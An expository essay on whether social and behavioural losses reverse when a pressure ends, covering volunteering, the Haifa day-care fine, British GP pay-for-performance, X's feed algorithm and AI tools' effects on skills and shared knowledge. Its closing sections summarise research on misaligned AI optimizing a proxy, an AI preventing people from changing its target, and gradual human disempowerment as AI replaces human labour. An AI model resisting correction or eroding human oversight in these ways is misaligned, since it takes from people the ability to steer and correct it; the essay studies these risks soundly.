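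The drop in volunteering in the United States reversed faster than any other loss described here. The federal agency AmeriCorps and the Census Bureau found that 30 percent of Americans volunteered through an organization in the year to September 2019. The figure fell to 23.2 percent in the 2021 survey, after the pandemic had closed many activities, and rose to 28.3 percent in the 2023 survey. The rate had recovered three quarters of its drop within two years. Most of the charities, schools and churches that used volunteers were still there when people were ready to return, and the pandemic had given people little reason to think others less honest.

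### Slow recovery, hysteresis or irreversible loss?

Most of these cases cannot test for hysteresis, because nobody observed what a partial cut in the pressure would have done. The Stasi disappeared without first being cut back, and the pandemic restrictions also ended completely. When trust or civic life recovers after such an ending, we cannot tell whether the pressure had to fall below the level that first caused the damage, and when it stays low, it is either recovering very slowly or lost for good.

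Russia comes closest to a test, because income there returned to roughly its old level. If trust there has two stable levels, it would not come back in the hard-hit regions until income rose well above its 2008 level. If trust was only recovering slowly, it would have kept rising even if income stayed at its old level.

| Case | Time between the end of the cause and the latest measurement | Most likely type |
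|---|---|---|
| US volunteering after the pandemic | about 2 years | slow recovery, at the fast end |
| East German volunteering and confidence in the police and courts | 32–34 years | slow recovery |
| East German trust in other people | 33 years | undecided: very slow recovery or irreversible loss |
| Russian regions where trust fell moderately | over 2 years after output recovered | slow recovery |
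| Russian regions where trust fell a lot | over 2 years after output recovered | undecided: slow recovery or hysteresis |
| Vaccination in Pakistan | pressure only partly ended | undecided |
| Trust among African groups that slave traders raided | more than a century | undecided: effect disputed, and new pressures followed |

None of these is a proven case of irreversible loss. A closed newspaper fits that definition better than a distrustful population, because even if readers and advertisers returned, someone would still have to found a new paper.

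The best evidence on East German trust will come from the children and grandchildren of people who lived under the regime. If their trust is close to western levels, the loss will largely disappear by about 2050 as older generations die. If it is not, researchers will need to find out whether families are passing distrust on or people in the East still have reasons for it. The remedy depends on the explanation, because better jobs and courts can remove a current reason for distrust but may do little about a habit learned at home.

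## What happens when a target or incentive is withdrawn?

Performance that a reward has raised often drops within a year of the reward ending. Lasting damage to people's motives seems less common. The best-known example comes from Israel, where day-care centres fined parents for arriving late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres cancelled the fine.

Withdrawing an incentive can provide a better test of hysteresis than the fall of a government or a recession, because similar people elsewhere often keep the incentive or never had it. The key comparison is between behaviour before the incentive was introduced and after it was withdrawn.

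### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. The contract specified no penalty for lateness. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they cancelled the fine without explanation.

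The average number of late pickups per centre each week was:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness stayed at about the same level when the fine ended, rather than rising again. The average of 16.4 during the fine includes the first weeks, when lateness was still climbing. By the last four weeks of the fine, lateness had reached 19.5. In the four weeks after the fine, the weekly averages were 16.2, 19.3, 20.5 and 18.8, with no sign of a decline.

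Behaviour had not recovered four weeks after the fine was removed, which could mean either that the loss was irreversible or that recovery was slow. Four weeks is a short time to distinguish the two. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that it should have been enough for parents to change back, because they had needed only two or three weeks to react to the fine. But people may take longer to resume a courtesy than to drop it.

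### Why did parents keep coming late?

In the first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations, parents took the fine as information about the worst penalty for lateness. Suppose coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent who values the child's place at 2,000 shekels and sees a 1 percent chance of losing it with one more late pickup. The expected cost of lateness is 20 shekels, so the parent arrives on time. The parent then infers from the fine that the worst penalty is 10 shekels, and starts coming late. Cancelling the fine makes lateness free, but it does not make the parent fear losing the place again.

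The second explanation is a changed norm. Before the fine, parents may have seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they should not take advantage of her. The fine turned her time into something they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini need a second norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing a separate norm for each fact is unsatisfying. In another of their experiments, people paid a tiny sum for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people offered nothing per answer, which suggests that merely mentioning a payment can change how people see a task.

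They also mention the possibility that lateness sustains itself once it is common, which would amount to two stable states. A teacher who has to wait for one child loses little by waiting for a second, so each parent has less reason to hurry when others are late. However, the six centres already averaged 1.6 late pickups a day before the fine, so even then a late parent was often not the only one.

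These explanations predict different recoveries. The centres took children aged one to four, so within about four years nearly all the families would be new. If the fine had only revealed that the manager was lenient, lateness should fall as families who had never seen the fine arrived, unless other parents told them about it. But if parents were copying each other, the new families would start coming late too. Counting late pickups a few years later could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

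### How reliable is the day-care result?

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, objected in 2005 that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown doubts that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each centre never seems to change. A reader replies that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may simply be the number registered. Another points out that four weeks is a short baseline for counts that vary so much. One centre recorded 10, 3, 14 and 9 late pickups in the four weeks before the fine.

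*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005, unpublished draft) repeated the experiment in ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls, this time tracking individual families. Lateness rose again under the fine and was even higher in the three weeks after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late from the start. This does not fit well with the idea that the fine mainly made considerate parents less considerate, although those parents may also have had less need to come late.

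In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) tried and failed to reproduce the effect. They described the day-care situation to people online and asked what they would do. Respondents expected to be late less often with a fine, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the original explanation requires. In a later version of the study, respondents also returned to their original answers once the fine ended. But the survey is weak evidence against a field experiment, because people may not know how they would behave, and few would admit to a researcher that a fine would make them less considerate.

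In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Requiring such people to compensate the partner did not change how many did the task on average, but people who cared about others did it less often and more selfish people did it more often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, so that it could not look like a purchase from the partner, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task. In *Fee vs Fine*, another experiment, money penalties also changed what people believed was socially acceptable.

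These experiments make the "price" explanation plausible, but they do not show how long the effect lasts. All the evidence that lateness continues after a fine is removed comes from the same two researchers, who followed the centres for three or four weeks. The result is some evidence that an incentive can do harm that its removal does not immediately reverse, but little evidence about whether the harm lasts for years.

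### Performance pay for family doctors

Britain has run a much larger test. From April 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid family doctors' practices for their performance on more than 150 indicators, such as the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control. The payments made up 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income. The National Health Service (NHS) stopped paying for many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland abolished the payments altogether in 2016.

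*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data to compare results with earlier trends. One year after payment ended, the median indicator was 10.7 percentage points below its expected level, and after three years it was 12.8 points below. At three years, the drop was at least 21 points for a quarter of the 31 indicators and less than about 4 points for another quarter.

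The losses were often larger than the gains. When payments began, the median indicator rose 6.1 points above trend in the first year but was only 0.7 points above it by the third. Larger losses than gains do not show that the scheme left care worse than before, because the gains were measured against the earlier trend. Suppose that 70 percent of patients were getting some check in 2004, and the figure was already rising by 3 points a year. If payments lifted it to 80 percent and it stayed there, the gain after three years would be only 1 point, because the old trend would have reached 79 percent anyway. If the figure then fell to 76 percent after payments ended, the loss would be 4 points, yet more patients would be getting the check than in 2004. Ho and colleagues also warn that they mostly had to compare gains on one set of indicators with losses on another.

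In a few programmes, performance seems to have fallen below where it started. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) cites the American health care group Kaiser Permanente, which stopped rewarding two kinds of screening. Screening for diabetic eye disease then fell by 3.1 percent a year and cervical screening by 1.6 percent, and the losses exceeded the earlier gains. In England, a payment for asking patients about their drinking brought no improvement when it began in 2008. After it ended in 2015, screening for alcohol use fell rapidly to below its 2008 level.

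### Did care get worse, or only the records?

A practice could earn money by recording care that it already gave, and stop recording it when the money stopped. Scotland's abolition helps to show how much this mattered, because the health service went on collecting the same data for three years while England kept paying. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared the two countries:

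| Indicator | Scotland compared with England after three years, in percentage points | How the information enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | −40.2 | staff tick a box |
| Foot check for diabetes | −22.8 | staff tick a box |
| Blood pressure control in people with hypertension | −13.7 | staff choose whether to enter a reading where it counts |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (loosest target) | −5.0 | the laboratory result arrives automatically |
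| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | −1.4, possibly chance | doctors prescribe electronically |

Indicators fell further the more they depended on someone choosing to record them. For example, a doctor can type a blood pressure reading into the notes, where it helps the patient but does not count towards the indicator. Without a reading in the right place, the patient counts as having uncontrolled blood pressure. Morales and colleagues concluded that abolition probably had only small negative effects on the care patients actually received.

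Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 2,819 English practices when payment for 12 quality indicators ended in 2014. Performance on all 12 fell within a year, while performance on six indicators that still earned money barely changed. Records of lifestyle advice to people with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 points, but most of that drop could be due to practices recording less of the advice they gave. Thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12.1 points, and their results are recorded automatically. Changes in record-keeping therefore cannot explain the whole decline, and some patients evidently missed tests they would have had under the scheme.

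Kontopantelis and colleagues found a more hopeful result for eight indicators that lost their payments earlier, in 2006 and 2011. Performance on most of them stayed about the same. But doctors still had a reason to do much of this work. For instance, a practice no longer earned money for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but it still earned money for controlling it and had to measure it to show that it was controlled.

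Flu vaccination for people with asthma is the most informative of the eight. By 2011–12, about two thirds of these patients had no other illness and were too young for practices to be paid for vaccinating them on other grounds. Yet six years after the payment ended, the vaccination rate was within a percentage point of its old level. Three years after abolition, Scotland's flu vaccination rates also did not differ clearly from England's. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that practices had made some tasks routine and that patients had come to expect them. A yearly vaccination may be easier to keep up by routine than a long conversation about diet.

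### What happened to the care that earned nothing?

All these figures measure care that the scheme had rewarded. When such care declines after a payment ends, patients lose a benefit of the payment. The harm from the scheme would appear in what it did not reward, such as care for other illnesses, time to listen, or seeing the same doctor each time. The case for slow recovery or lasting loss depends on what happened to these unrewarded parts of care after 2016.

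There was probably some harm to reverse, although it was small on the available measures. Ho and colleagues report that, three years after payments began, the median for 19 indicators the scheme never rewarded was 1.9 points below its earlier trend. For simple tasks, such as taking a measurement during a visit, it was 4.3 points below. Surveys also found that continuity of care got slightly worse. In interviews, many practice staff said the scheme had drawn attention away from unrewarded care and from patients' own concerns.

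Nobody has measured whether these losses reversed in Scotland. Morales and colleagues could not examine unrewarded care because the data do not exist. The Scottish government had abolished the scheme partly to give doctors more time for patients, so it hoped for an improvement.

*Primary care transformation in Scotland* provides the closest evidence, from interviews with 30 patients about changes since a new doctors' contract began in April 2018. The patients complained that doctors were hard to see, consultations were short, and continuity and their relationship with the doctor had suffered, which does not suggest a recovery. But they blamed the pandemic, and the new contract had also moved some first appointments from doctors to nurses and other staff. With 30 interviews and no comparison from before 2016, we cannot tell what effect ending the payments had.

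In Britain, ending the payments soon undid much of the improvement they had produced in medical records and some of the improvement in actual care. It is unknown whether the neglected parts of care recovered, and the same will be true of any scheme whose managers measure only what they pay for. Morales and colleagues recommend that health services keep collecting data after a payment ends. The services would also need to measure unrewarded care before the scheme begins.

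### Payments for conservation

Conservation researchers have looked more directly at whether payment damages people's motives. Many governments and charities pay landowners to protect forests or water, often for only a few years. Critics fear *crowding out*, in which people who used to conserve for their own reasons start doing it for money and then stop when the payments end.

In experiments, payments for conservation increased it while they lasted. After the payments ended, people did not seem, on average, to conserve less than they would have without them. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined these experiments, in which 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions.

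In one of the larger experiments of this kind, Moros et al. (2022) offered payments to 676 farmers in Colombia, either individually or as a group. Moros, Vélez and colleagues report that when the payments ended, contributions at worst fell back to their earlier level. Outside the laboratory, Steimanis and his co-workers similarly found that people dropped from a Colombian programme while it was still running did not lose motivation or donate less.

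Most of the experiments cannot test for lasting effects because they measure behaviour within minutes of a payment ending, and people's attitudes to a forest are unlikely to change much in an afternoon of games. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* by studying a real programme in western Uganda six years after its last payment. For two years, the programme had paid landowners in randomly chosen villages to keep their forest and plant native trees.

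The researchers offered 753 landowners a choice of six packages of free seedlings, each with a different mix of native trees and eucalyptus. Eucalyptus grows faster and earns money sooner, but harms soil and groundwater. In villages where the programme had paid people, landowners chose packages with 60.6 percent native trees on average, compared with 57.5 percent in the other villages, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' scores for motivation to plant native trees were almost identical, at 0.787 and 0.783 on a scale from 0 to 1.

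A rough calculation suggests that the study could have missed a fall of up to about 3 percentage points in the share of native trees if landowners made their choices independently. Neighbours influence one another, so it could have missed a larger fall. Some landowners in the paid villages also never joined the programme, so the results would understate any harm to those who did. Even so, six years is long enough that a large loss of motivation would have shown up.

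Landowners had lost so much forest since 2011 that some had none left, so the researchers offered seedlings instead of measuring conservation. People can remain willing to protect a resource after payments end, even if the resource itself is lost.

A short dip in effort after a reward ends can also be mistaken for a lasting loss of motivation if a study ends too soon. In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017), Goswami and Urminsky found that people put less into a task just after a reward for it stopped, but then returned to their original level of effort or above it. The dip was smaller when the task was easier or the reward was larger. The researchers attribute it to people wanting a break after working hard, not to lost interest.

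### When does the harm last?

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. In Haifa the incentive was a fine and the follow-up lasted four weeks, while in Uganda the incentive was a payment and the follow-up lasted six years. Still, the cases suggest some conditions under which ending an incentive is less likely to undo its effects.

Harm may last when an incentive teaches people something that they cannot unlearn. The Haifa fine suggested to parents that nothing worse would happen to them for being late, and cancelling it did not make them unsure again. People learn nothing comparable from a payment for protecting trees. Such harm is irreversible in the sense used here because removing the incentive does not undo it, though another measure might. Gneezy and Rustichini note that many American day-care centres charge a large fee that grows with each minute of delay, and that parents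 there seem to be late only rarely.

Payments also risk replacing goodwill, but the evidence is mixed on how often this does lasting damage. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, only people who cared about others reacted badly to compensating a partner, so a community that depends heavily on goodwill has more to lose. But the meta-analysis by Vorlaufer and colleagues found that the effects after payments ended were no worse where people conserve for the benefit of others than where they conserve for themselves.

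Performance is more likely to fall when the reward paid for the staff or time that the work required. A practice that used its bonus to employ a nurse for diabetic foot checks may no longer be able to employ one, even if its doctors still value the checks. In three of the studies that Morales and colleagues cite, care did not decline after payments ended, and in all three the payments had been only part of a wider effort to improve care. A decline caused by losing staff is easier to reverse than one caused by a change of motive, since a health service can hire another nurse.

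How long an incentive has been in place may matter too, but none of these studies tested it. Ugandan landowners were paid for two years and could remember managing their forests without the payments. Scotland's scheme lasted twelve years, so a doctor who entered general practice there after 2004 had never worked in it without the scheme. If such doctors learned what good care is from the scheme, abolishing it would not by itself change their idea of good care.

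## What persists after an optimizing algorithm or AI tool is switched off?

When people lose access to a feed algorithm or an AI tool, its direct help ends at once, but they keep some of what they picked up while using it. After leaving the algorithmic feed on the social network X, users kept following the accounts they already followed. Students who lost access to ChatGPT were soon no more creative than other students, although their ideas may have stayed slightly more alike. Researchers have mostly tracked people for minutes or weeks, which is too short to tell lasting change from slow recovery.

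### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. It favoured posts that drew a strong response, averaging 13,212 likes per post compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also contained more posts by conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many from news organizations.

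Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

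The researchers combined answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved the index only 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, a change chance could easily explain. The switch-off group was three times as large as the switch-on group, so even a reversal of 0.05 would probably have been detected.

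The averages at the end of the seven weeks show the asymmetry:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top policy priorities that Republicans share | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
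| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

A shift towards conservative views is not damage in itself. The experiment matters here because it tested whether removing an influence undoes its effect.

### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Users who were new to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, while users who left it kept following much the same kinds of accounts. Since a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, those who left went on seeing many of the same people.

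A browser extension recorded both the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 599 participants. Among people who had switched to the algorithmic feed, the unused chronological feed contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their original feed.

The algorithm adds to the list of accounts a user follows, and switching it off removes none of them, much as diverting sewage from a lake leaves phosphorus in the mud. Users can unfollow accounts, but they have little reason to do so if they enjoy the posts. Asking some users to clear their lists when they leave the algorithmic feed would test this explanation directly.

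The evidence that the effect persists is indirect, because the researchers switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, but never both for the same person. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) therefore overstates the finding when it reports that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

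Some recovery may also have happened before the study began. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many people in the chronological group had probably used it before. If its influence had never faded, another seven weeks of it should have changed their views little. Their views did change, so either the earlier influence had faded or the algorithm had changed since they left it.

Seven weeks may be too short to see a reversal if people lose interest in old accounts gradually. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change in either group, so the experiment cannot show whether such changes would last. These deeper identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, according to the University of St.Gallen. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and the change in views seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

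### Rereading the null result from Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. These results do not necessarily mean that the algorithms had little political effect.

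The X experiment undermines that conclusion, because switching the algorithm off also had no effect there, but switching it on did. A test that only removes an influence cannot detect effects that persist after the removal. Similarly, someone who diverted sewage from Lake Trummen and saw no improvement seven weeks later might have concluded that sewage was harmless.

The result from Meta's platforms could also mean that the algorithms never had a political effect. To test this, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, which is difficult on a platform where nearly everyone already uses it.

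Leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. If those accounts sustain the effect, leaving should change attitudes more than switching feeds does. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this prediction. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, although that effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

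In the 2018 experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, people also used Facebook less after the four-week break ended. A break can therefore weaken the habit of using a platform. But the researchers measured polarization at the end of the break, so the experiment does not show whether polarization rose again once people returned to Facebook.

### Creative work without ChatGPT

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students two creative tasks a day for a week. Students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object in one task, and proposed new features for a product in the other. About half the students could use ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7, and in a follow-up on day 30.

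With ChatGPT, students produced more ideas that judges rated as new and useful. On day 6, the novelty score for the first task averaged 39.8 in the ChatGPT group and 14.8 in the other. A day later, without ChatGPT, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is a lost benefit rather than lasting damage, because the former ChatGPT users did no worse than students who never had access to it. They did slightly better on two measures, the usefulness of their product ideas on day 7 and the novelty of the uses they came up with for objects on day 30. The paper's text describes both differences as insignificant, but its detailed results mark them as significant.

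The more worrying finding concerns variety. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the students' answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. The scores for the object task were:

| | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Other group | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT available to the first group | no | yes | no | no |

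The gap in similarity between the groups shrank from 0.15 on day 6 to 0.06 on day 30, so most of the extra sameness disappeared once the tool was gone. The researchers report that the remaining gap is statistically significant, but it comes from one three-minute task. The similarity scores also compare pairs of answers, and the 465 pairs formed by 31 students are not independent, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

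The students may have learned what kinds of ideas ChatGPT suggests and kept using them, just as parents in Haifa could not unlearn what they had learned about lateness from the fine. If so, the students' ideas should become less alike as they meet other ideas. A second follow-up after a year would show whether this happens.

### Giving up sooner

Current AI assistants are built to give immediate, complete answers, which can neglect the user's learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the consequences in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while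 those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the first 12 problems, but weak students with an assistant could reach the cutoff by copying answers. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the assistant was available. The gap in correct answers shrank to about six points (71 against 77 percent), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

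The harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers outright. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those who had worked alone. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

These tests came immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and people earned nothing extra for a correct answer. They may have tried less because they were annoyed at losing the tool. Goswami and Urminsky found a similar dip in effort when a reward ended, and it soon passed. The paper also cites longer studies, including one in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse afterwards. Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already had is mostly correlational.

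*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found no such harm. After a work task in which some people had an AI assistant, everyone answered questions without one. Former users did no worse, and those with less education did slightly better. The questions were about the same task, so former users could reuse what the assistant had told them, whereas participants in the fraction experiments had to solve new problems. Using an assistant may therefore leave people better informed about the problem it helped with but less practised at solving new ones.

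### How shared knowledge could collapse

Experiments on individuals miss one possible effect of AI, because people also learn from what others have worked out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to understand both the disease and the patient's symptoms. Effort to learn produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug solves their own problem and can also post the solution for others.

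AI in the model gives accurate advice about particular cases, so people make less effort and add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. When that stock shrinks, effort pays off less, and people make even less of it. This is a positive feedback. The stock X changes from one period to the next according to

X(next) = 1/(D + 1/(X + kE))

E is total effort, k is the general knowledge that each unit of effort adds, and D is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

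Whether the feedback can trap society depends on how sharply people respond to incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for learning falls by 1 percent. When the stock X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², but the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If a small stock that is just maintaining itself halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a half, so the stock grows back. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking.

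Two stable states are therefore possible only if ε is above 4. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but that knowledge recovers if people stop using AI.

Above 4, a high level of knowledge can persist only while the AI's accuracy is below a collapse threshold. Above that threshold, knowledge falls towards zero. There is no recovery threshold, because zero knowledge is stable even without AI. But the decline takes time, and removing the AI restores knowledge if the stock is still above a critical level. That critical level is higher when AI is more accurate, so a stock that would recover under a complete ban may keep shrinking under a partial limit. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy in such a case is a temporary ban followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The polluted lake shared by two communities needed a similar remedy, a deep cut followed by a return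 to moderate use.

### What the collapse depends on

With an ε of 4, halving the reward for learning cuts effort by about 94 percent, which is a very strong response. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured ε. Its value is probably lower where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do.

The threshold of 4 also depends on public contributions falling in proportion to private effort. If people who halved their effort contributed only about 30 percent less, ε would have to exceed 8 for a trap to exist.

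Total collapse also requires that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, and that AI produces no general knowledge itself. The second assumption already fails in fields such as mathematics, where AI systems find new results that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which AI adds its own discoveries. Knowledge cannot fall to zero in that version, though more accurate AI still lowers it. They do not establish whether that version always has a second stable state, so the prediction of an irreversible trap is much less secure than the prediction that knowledge declines.

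In the basic model, each generation lives for one period and everyone in it is alike. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that overlapping generations would change the conclusions about stability. If older people who learned without AI keep teaching, they could at least slow the decline and leave more time to notice it.

The main evidence from outside the model is a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline supports the claim that people contribute less when AI can answer their questions privately, but it does not show that programmers collectively know less or that contributions would stay low if the AI disappeared.

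### How shared beliefs could lock in

A society could also keep its knowledge but lose its variety of beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and an AI's answer. The AI learns its answer from the same people. They treat this answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice and become too confident.

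The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the AI's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the AI. If the product is below 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group settles on a false belief. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both trust weights exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while trust stays high. If users stopped trusting the AI altogether, each would immediately return to an estimate based on private evidence. If the product fell only to 0.9, the excess confidence would shrink by a tenth every two rounds, and users' beliefs would eventually converge on the truth. Lock-in starts and ends at the same threshold, 1, so the model has no hysteresis. It also doesn't have two fixed resting points, since the false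 belief can take any value, depending on early chance errors.

Recovery is this easy because people in the model keep gathering evidence throughout and remember all of it. If they relied on the AI so heavily that they stopped gathering evidence, as in the knowledge-collapse model, they would have little private evidence to return to.

Evidence from real conversations for a loss of variety is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' topics were in about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety tended to turn downwards when a new model version was released, although the researchers could not rule out other causes. They had no data on people who stopped using ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether the lost variety returns.

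How quickly an AI learns from its users may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that when a system that pools people's beliefs updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings, but slower updating makes this possible. Systems trained on local or specialized data improve learning in every setting they consider, while replacing those systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

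## Can early correction prevent the loss, or a strong push undo it?

Early correction can prevent a lasting loss, sometimes even after the pressure has passed the collapse threshold. A strong push can also restore a degraded system, but the gain lasts only if the pressure is low enough for the good state to persist. Both points bear on a dispute about AI, over whether societies will keep correcting their proxies or lose the ability to do so.

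### Correcting the proxy as you go

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses the optimistic view as a mathematical model. A designer cares about several features of the world but gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of them. The system raises those features step by step, and because resources are limited, this eventually reduces others. If the designer never changes the proxy, the harm eventually outweighs the gain, provided that each feature brings less value or costs more as it grows and that the neglected features can fall far enough. But if the designer can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each round can bring an improvement.

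One example in the paper is a feed with four equally valuable features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose a feed built to maximize revenue and engagement has reached scores of 7, 7, 1 and 1, a total of 16. The designer now makes diversity and well-being the target. Lowering revenue from 7 to 6.9 frees enough resources to raise diversity from 1 to about 1.55, because the neglected features take the fewest resources to improve. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each feature.

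Improvement is guaranteed only if the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and does not stop people from changing its target. The designer must also know which features matter most at each point.

In the model, total value never falls if every update arrives in time, whether or not a neglected good can recover. Using the model to argue that late correction is good enough requires assuming that it can. Like Neth's model of happiness and beauty, the model assumes that a neglected good stays as easy to produce as before, but a real feed might not regain its diversity if the contributors who made it diverse have left. Even timely updates might allow a lasting loss, because total value could keep rising while a neglected stock fell past its collapse threshold.

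### Losing the ability to correct

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to make societies much better at getting what they can measure, to the detriment of what they can't. He thinks people could lose the ability to steer society, and that the last chance to prevent this would come before any obvious disaster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, so people have influence even where they have no vote. If AI does the work, that influence shrinks. The paper compares this to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because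 they ran on human labour, but a state that ran on AI would not face that limit.

The economy, culture and the state would not reliably correct each other either. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A remedy in one area can also weaken another. If governments tax AI profits and pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

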